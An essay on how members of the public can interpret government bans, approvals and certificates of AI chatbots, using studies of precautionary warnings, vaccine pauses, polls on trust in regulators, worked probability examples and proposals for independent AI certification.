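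Officials who aren't sure whether radiation is dangerous would take a precaution either way, so the precaution should be weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. But a reader who knows little about radiation may assume that officials wouldn't go to the trouble if nothing were wrong.

Wiedemann, Schütz and colleagues later ran a version of the experiment in nine countries for *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (2013). Results varied by country and only partly supported the idea that precautions raise worry. Where there was an effect, it was weaker than before. None of the results supported the politicians' hope that precautions would reduce concern. So a ministry that bans a chatbot from its own laptops "as a precaution" will probably not reassure anyone, and it may alarm a few people about the app on their own phones.

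### What vaccine pauses did to confidence

In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, paused the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19 after reports of unusual blood clots. YouGov polled people in several of these countries that month. The share who thought the vaccine unsafe had risen since February by 15 points in Germany, to 55%, and by 18 in France, to 61%. It had risen by 27 points in both Spain, to 52%, and Italy, to 43%. In Britain, which didn't pause the vaccine, 77% still thought it safe.

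Comparing these countries with Britain doesn't isolate the effect of the pauses. Britons read about the clots too, but British scientists had developed the vaccine, and millions of Britons had already had it or knew somebody who had. People also heard about the clots and the pauses within the same few days, so a poll can't separate fear of the clots from fear caused by the pauses.

The fall was at least partly justified. European regulators at first backed the vaccine, then in April listed the clots as a very rare side effect. People were right to become a little more wary, but concluding that the vaccine was simply unsafe was a large overreaction, since for most adults Covid was far more dangerous.

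American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April 2021, after six cases of a rare type of blood clot among nearly seven million recipients. They lifted the pause ten days later. In a survey that month by KFF, a health research organisation, 46% of Americans were confident that the vaccine was safe, compared with about 70% for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

People seem to have applied the warning only to the product officials had named. Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines stayed high in the United States, and people in Europe also distinguished AstraZeneca from the other vaccines. Many officials had feared a worse reaction. Making this distinction is much easier with vaccines than with AI. A patient gets a named vaccine, but a person who has read that officials banned DeepSeek may not know that another company's app uses a model built from DeepSeek's.

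The vaccine pause was much more informative than most AI bans. The regulators who ordered it had examined the product, and they explained their reason and published the number of cases. Even so, the public overreacted to a risk of about one in a million. People have trouble with very small probabilities, and a pause looks the same to them however many cases officials found.

### Whom people trust to judge

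Several of these results depend on whether people trust the issuer. A seal worked for people who trusted the organization behind it, and the Pentagon's ban meant little to people who distrusted the Pentagon.

People mostly want whoever awards a label to be independent. The Swiss interviewees said that the certifier should have no financial ties to the companies it certifies, and one suggested a non-governmental organisation "without any vested interest". Consumers also seem to prefer non-profit certifiers to commercial ones. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, most of whom had some experience of building or running AI. The practitioners agreed that the credibility of the labelling authority mattered a great deal to their trust, but disagreed about whether companies could certify themselves.

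These preferences are sensible, given what happened to the pollution audits in Gujarat when factories paid their own auditors. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an issuer is independent. TRUSTe started as a non-profit, so it looked like what the interviewees asked for. People who trust an issuer because of its reputation will trust its label more, but this makes their judgment more accurate only if the reputation is deserved.

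People disagree sharply about whether governments are independent judges of AI. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various authorities to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, with 89% in India and 22% in Greece. Many people trusted foreign authorities less, with medians of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A Chinese registration would therefore do little to reassure most people outside China about a chatbot, even if the tests behind it were good.

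In a Pew survey conducted a few months into President Trump's second term, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI well and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans and people who lean Republican (54%) than among Democrats and those who lean Democratic (36%). People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, so the gap might well have been reversed a year earlier.

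The wording of the question matters too. In a 2025 poll of 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos, only 31% of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. Both surveys came before the official actions against Anthropic and before most of the incidents that have made AI regulation front-page news in 2026, so the figures may have changed.

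Many people who doubt that their government regulates AI properly still want it regulated. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70% thought AI needed regulating, but only 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

Distrust of officials can also cause two people who agreed about a system to disagree after it is banned. Suppose both think there is a 20% chance that the system is risky. The first thinks officials are four times as likely to ban a risky system as a safe one, and raises the estimate to 50% after the ban. The second thinks officials ban whichever companies have annoyed the president, and keeps the estimate at 20%. More publicity for the ban won't resolve their disagreement, because it comes from their different views of the officials.

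## How public trust should respond, and what governments could publish

Someone who hears that a government has banned or approved an AI system usually can't test the system and has no time to study the officials. They can still learn a good deal by asking six questions:

1. What did the officials decide, and about which risk?
2. Does that risk matter for my own use?
3. Would the officials have decided the same way if the system were safe?
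4. Can people outside the government see the evidence?
5. Did this authority look for itself or follow others?
6. What has changed in the system since?

Anyone who answers no to question 2 can stop there. For everyone else, a rule of thumb with guessed multipliers can replace most of the arithmetic. If officials would have acted anyway, the estimate of risk stays the same. If that isn't clear, the odds of risk double after a ban and halve after an approval. Multiplying or dividing the odds by five or more is justified only if officials examined the system itself and published what they found. Starting from a 20% risk, a ban would raise the estimate to 33% if the odds double and to 56% if they are multiplied by five.

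### A student and a banned chatbot

Suppose a ministry bans a foreign chatbot from staff laptops because the company stores chats in its home country, where the state can demand them. A 17-year-old who uses the same chatbot for history and maths homework wonders whether to stop.

Suppose a ministry bans a homework chatbot because it is worried about who can read the chats, while a student who uses it mostly cares whether the answers are right. A bad chatbot gets 30% of her questions wrong and a good one gets 5% wrong, and before the ban she thought there was a 30% chance that this one was bad. The ministry never checked the answers, but a company that is careless with data may be a little careless in general, so assume the ministry bans 60% of bad chatbots and 50% of good ones. Her estimate should then rise from 30% to 34%. If five more countries ban the app that month and cite the same line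 of the same privacy policy, her estimate should stay at 34%, because they are relying on the same evidence.

She can learn much more from an evening of checking the chatbot against a textbook than from six governments' bans, because checking tests what she wants to know. If she asks ten questions with answers she can look up, and the chatbot gets them all right, the chance that it is bad falls to about 2%. A bad chatbot would get all ten right about 3% of the time, and a good one about 60%.

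She should believe the ministry about the data, since anyone can read the privacy policy. Her essay on the French Revolution is of no use to a spy agency, but teenagers also ask chatbots about their health and their friends. She could reasonably keep using the chatbot for homework and stop telling it anything private. If her laptop belongs to a parent who works at the ministry, the ban does apply to her.

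### A patient and an old certificate

Suppose a health app has a chatbot that advises people on their symptoms. An independent body tested the chatbot 14 months ago and certified it. The company has since replaced the chatbot's model.

Suppose half the companies in this market are careful and half are careless. A careful company's chatbot has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault and a careless company's has a 50% chance, so the risk for an unknown chatbot is 30%. The certifier passes 90% of sound chatbots and 15% of dangerous ones. A pass lowers the risk for the tested version from 30% to 7%.

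But nobody can use that version any more. The pass is still evidence about the company, because careful companies pass more often. It raises the chance that the company is careful from 50% to 61%, which lowers the risk for the new model from 30% to 26%. The app still shows the same logo, but the certificate lowered the estimated risk by 23 percentage points for the old model and lowers it by 4 for the new one.

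The patient should therefore check the certificate for the version, the date and the use that the certifier tested. If the certifier tested advice for adults with minor complaints, a parent asking about a baby's fever can learn almost nothing from the pass. The patient, unlike the student, can't look up the right answers. A 26% risk may be acceptable for someone preparing questions for a doctor, but it is far too high for someone choosing a drug dose.

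### Defer, discount or regulate

Some people would say that laypeople should simply defer to the regulator, because those who second-guess officials will do worse on average. Philosophers have defended similar ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that we need more information than we can gather and verify ourselves. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that we are entitled to trust people to do what a norm requires of them, without positive evidence, unless we have a reason for doubt. That would seem to cover a regulator with a legal duty to assess safety.

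Simple arithmetic also supports deference. If officials are right about a system 80% of the time and a member of the public is right 60% of the time, the officials are right in 73% of the cases where the two disagree. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the British philosopher O'Neill illustrates the harm second-guessing can do with the example of parents who refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

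But people can only defer on a question that officials have answered. A student who gives up her chatbot isn't deferring to the ministry, because it expressed no opinion about homework. People also fairly often have reason to doubt officials' judgment, as when a federal judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Other people's deference isn't a further reason to defer. O'Neill warns against placing trust "lemming-like, where others place it".

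A more sceptical view is that people should heavily discount official decisions and rely on independent tests. This works well for the student, and for anyone who downloads a model and runs it at home. But tests of a model's answers can't show where a company keeps its users' chats or whom it shares them with. South Korea's privacy regulator investigated DeepSeek and found that it was passing on users' prompts. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that such tests can miss harm, or a lack of benefit, that appears once people use the model in their work.

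Combining test scores can also mislead people. O'Neill complains that school league tables treat exam passes in every subject as equivalent, though few people believe they are. An AI leaderboard that averages scores in coding, chemistry and law has the same flaw. In a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), she writes that consumer rankings help people place trust only if a representative sample has rated standardised products. Chatbot rankings based on visitors' votes usually meet neither condition, because the voters are volunteers and the companies keep changing the product.

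Others say the public shouldn't have to interpret bans and labels, because regulation should make AI products safe enough to use without doing so. Hardly anyone in a rich country researches the tap water before drinking it. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, called for drug-style oversight, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before release. The article treats this as a sign that the administration was close to overreaching.

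In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) accepts part of this argument: "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." But she thinks all guarantees are incomplete, because the people who check them also need checking, so at some point people have to trust. A guarantee would be especially hard to give for a chatbot, because one person asks it for a poem and another for a drug dose. Even though medicines need approval, patients still read the leaflet and ask the pharmacist.

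The case for regulation is much stronger when the risk falls on people other than the user. If a model helps a stranger make a dangerous virus, other people aren't protected by having chosen their own chatbots carefully. O'Neill notes that nobody can opt out of public harms. Labelling a chatbot or banning it from government laptops does not protect bystanders, who depend on rules that bind the developer.

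For risks to the user, deferring to officials is probably the best of the three policies for most people, as long as they check what the officials decided. Tests deserve more weight when the user can repeat them, or when officials never examined the model.

### When everyone hears the same announcement

The student can decide alone, but many people who choose AI systems also want to match others' choices. A school may want the chatbot that neighbouring schools use, and a small firm may want one that its clients won't object to. Morris and Shin (2002) showed in *Social Value of Public Information* that people in this position can give a public announcement too much weight, even if they are rational.

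In their model, everyone estimates an unknown quantity, such as how risky a system is, using private information and a public announcement. People lose points for being far from the truth and for being far from what others choose. A number *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on matching others. If *r* is 0, people weigh the two sources by their accuracy. If *r* is higher, the announcement also helps each person guess what others will do, because everyone has heard it.

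The announcement has accuracy α and private information has accuracy β, where accuracy is one divided by the variance of the error. The announcement should get a weight of α / (α + β), but people give it α / (α + (1 − *r*)β). The table shows the results if *r* is 0.75. Errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the error with no announcement is 1.

| Announcement | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Error | Error if people weighed it correctly |
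|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | – |
| Eight times as noisy as private information | 11% | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| As accurate as private information | 50% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In the noisy case, people end up further from the truth than if officials had kept quiet. Private information loses influence even if everyone decides at the same moment, unlike in an information cascade, where people decide in turn and follow those who went before.

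In a reply to Morris and Shin, Svensson (2006) showed that making an announcement more accurate does harm only if people care more about matching each other than about the truth and the announcement is more than eight times as noisy as their private information. Morris and Shin were thinking mainly of central banks, which spend far more on studying the economy than any one trader does. Svensson also showed that an announcement as accurate as private information is always better than silence.

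Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these points but noted that the accuracy an announcement needs to be better than no announcement can be high. When *r* is 0.95, it has to be 90% as accurate as private information. They also pointed out that if everyone shares a mistaken conventional wisdom, people's private information isn't independent, and the worry applies again.

How far this applies to AI depends on what people think an announcement is about. A regulator that has tested a model for months knows more than a school does, so Svensson's reply holds. But a procurement ban over data storage is an extremely noisy signal of how good a chatbot's answers are. A firm that has used the chatbot for a year may well know more than eight times as much about the quality of its answers, and still drop it because it expects its clients to drop it.

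Two later papers suggest that the problem could be worse. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's conclusions become considerably stronger when the authority also acts on the economy directly, as a government does when it bans a product. In the model of Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019), in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, people who want to match each other overreact to public announcements twice, first by paying more attention to them and then by giving them more weight. However, the paper also notes that central banks' announcements affect the economy less in practice than theory predicts. Nobody seems to have measured how much schools or firms care about matching each other when they choose AI tools.

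Governments could reduce the problem by stating in one sentence of each announcement what officials did not examine. The ministry in the student's case could have written, "We did not assess the accuracy of the chatbot's answers."

### Reasons, test results and secrecy

Governments would help most by publishing their reasons and test results. Readers could then see which risk officials examined and whether the finding matters to them, and other governments could check the evidence instead of copying the ban. Publishing takes officials' time and may expose companies' trade secrets. It can also make documents less frank. O'Neill observes that people who know everything they write will become public may massage the truth, as when head teachers write bland references.

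Governments sometimes have strong security reasons for secrecy. If testers find a phrase that makes a model explain how to break into a power company's network, publishing it before the developer fixes the fault would help attackers. Intelligence agencies also have to protect their sources.

But officials can usually describe a fault without explaining how to exploit it. The Commerce Department could have done that when it restricted Fable 5. Governments could also follow the practice of security researchers, who commonly give the maker of ordinary software about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details.

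In *Locked Down*, an essay on AI and national security, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real but warns that blind trust in secret decisions would concentrate power over AI in the intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants to divide that power among agencies, branches of government and outside groups. For example, a legislative committee or outside testers with security clearance could read the secret file behind a ban and tell the public whether it supports the decision.

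O'Neill thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. By that standard, a government that admits it can't give its reason does less harm than one that makes up a presentable reason.

### Conditions for lifting a ban, and dates for review

A stated condition for lifting a ban shows readers what the ban is for and lets other developers check whether their own products have the same problem. During the June 2026 export controls, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, published in Transformer, which covers AI, complained that no rules described how the government could switch off such a model.

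The Commerce Department described some of its terms after it lifted the controls. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. Because these are promises about the company's conduct and don't include any result the model had to achieve, another developer couldn't use them to predict whether its own model would be restricted.

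Officials lose some bargaining power when they publish conditions. Companies will also work to meet the exact conditions and may neglect everything else, much as O'Neill says schools have reason to choose an easier exam board when the government ranks them by results. Some bans, such as Congress's exclusion of DeepSeek, have no condition that a better product could meet. If the announcement said so, readers would know that the ban isn't a judgment of how the models behave.

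Review dates deal with outdated approvals and bans that nobody has looked at again. A yearly review wouldn't have helped the patient much if the company had replaced the model a month after the test. It would be better for an AI system's approval to lapse when the company replaces the model, and for the certifier to repeat at least a sample of the tests. Retesting is expensive for products that change every few weeks, and overworked reviewers may start to approve everything, in which case the public would learn nothing from a renewal.

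For bans, a fixed review date takes less work and is more useful. Officials would have to say every two years, for instance, whether the original reason for the ban still holds. The main drawback is that a company might wait for the review date instead of fixing the fault.

### Graded labels and independent auditors

Graded labels would show whether a system passed easily or barely, and the German experiments suggest that people would respond to the grades. But certifiers would have to defend every borderline grade, and fewer companies may apply than would for a simple pass.

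An overall grade could hide what matters most to the user. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recommend learning from LEED, which rates green buildings at one of four levels based on their total credits for energy, water, materials and other categories. A building can therefore make up for poor water use with good materials. That is fine for a building, but good paperwork shouldn't make up for a medical chatbot's dangerous advice. Separate grades for accuracy, privacy and resistance to misuse would be less tidy, but the student and the patient could each check the one they need.

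Preventing companies from choosing or paying their own auditors would reduce false passes, as it did among polluting factories in Gujarat. A levy on developers, held in a central fund, could pay for the audits instead, which seems fairer than charging taxpayers. Not all of the industry opposes outside testing. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" on 10 June, two days before the government restricted his company's models.

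Auditors who are independent of AI companies may still depend on a government that has a stake in the results. A government that wants people at home and abroad to believe test results could fund several testing bodies and let each publish without asking permission.

### Shielding officials, and a public database of risks

Kuran and Sunstein, who described how alarm about a risk can feed on itself, proposed several ways to protect officials from that alarm. A congressional committee would rank risks so that Congress could act "when the iron is cold". Outside scientists would review agencies' evidence, anonymously if necessary, since they too might be afraid to contradict a popular fear. A stronger White House office would check whether the costs of new rules were out of proportion to their benefits.

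These reforms would slow hasty bans, but they would also slow necessary ones and make it harder for voters to correct insulated officials. Kuran and Sunstein admit that public alarm sometimes draws attention to a serious danger that officials have neglected. Their plan also protects officials from public pressure, when in some AI cases the pressure comes from the government's own leaders. The ban on Anthropic began with the president and the defence secretary, and a White House office can't do much to resist the president.

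Their other proposal, a public website about risks, suits AI better. As they described it in 1999, the site would give the probability of each danger in terms a high-school student could follow, with more technical layers underneath and both sides of any scientific dispute. It would show how other countries handle the same risk, and compare anonymous opinion surveys with non-anonymous ones to reveal doubts that people were afraid to voice. They wanted an independent body like Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, to run it, because people would suspect a government site of political bias.

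A version for AI could list every official ban and approval and state which risk officials examined, which version they tested, and whether they did their own investigation or relied on someone else's. Readers could then see, for example, that ten bans rested on three investigations. The site would need constant updating. Kuran and Sunstein concede that many people would never consult such a site, but journalists could, and most people hear about bans from them.

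### Independent certification of AI

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a single certification scheme with several tiers. They compared ten existing schemes and tools, from the EU AI Act to companies' own toolkits, and judged that only Switzerland's Digital Trust Label gave buyers a strong signal. None of the ten required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves.

Under the proposal, a developer could reach the lowest tier with evidence that responsible companies already collect, such as test results and incident records, once independent certifiers verified it. Higher tiers would require evidence of good results in real use. This addresses the problem that careful companies have little to gain from the expense of being careful because they can't prove it. In a survey that the proposal cites, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners thought that companies with more responsible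 AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject.

One objection to the proposal is that this is a job for legislators, but it is reasonable to answer that laws take too long. A voluntary certificate can also spread without a law. SOC 2, an independent audit of how a company protects its clients' data, spread because corporate customers began to demand it from their suppliers. But a certificate that every buyer demands is hardly voluntary, and a start-up may struggle to afford it. It is also much harder to prove that a chatbot does people good than to show that it avoids a particular harm.

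Under the proposal, certifiers must have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, which will be the hardest condition to meet. If developers pay the certifiers, the scheme could end up like TRUSTe's privacy seal.

Connecticut may provide the first evidence. In June 2026 its governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet goals set by the state. The public will learn most from the pilot if the state publishes failures as well as passes, and has someone else retest a random sample of the systems that passed.
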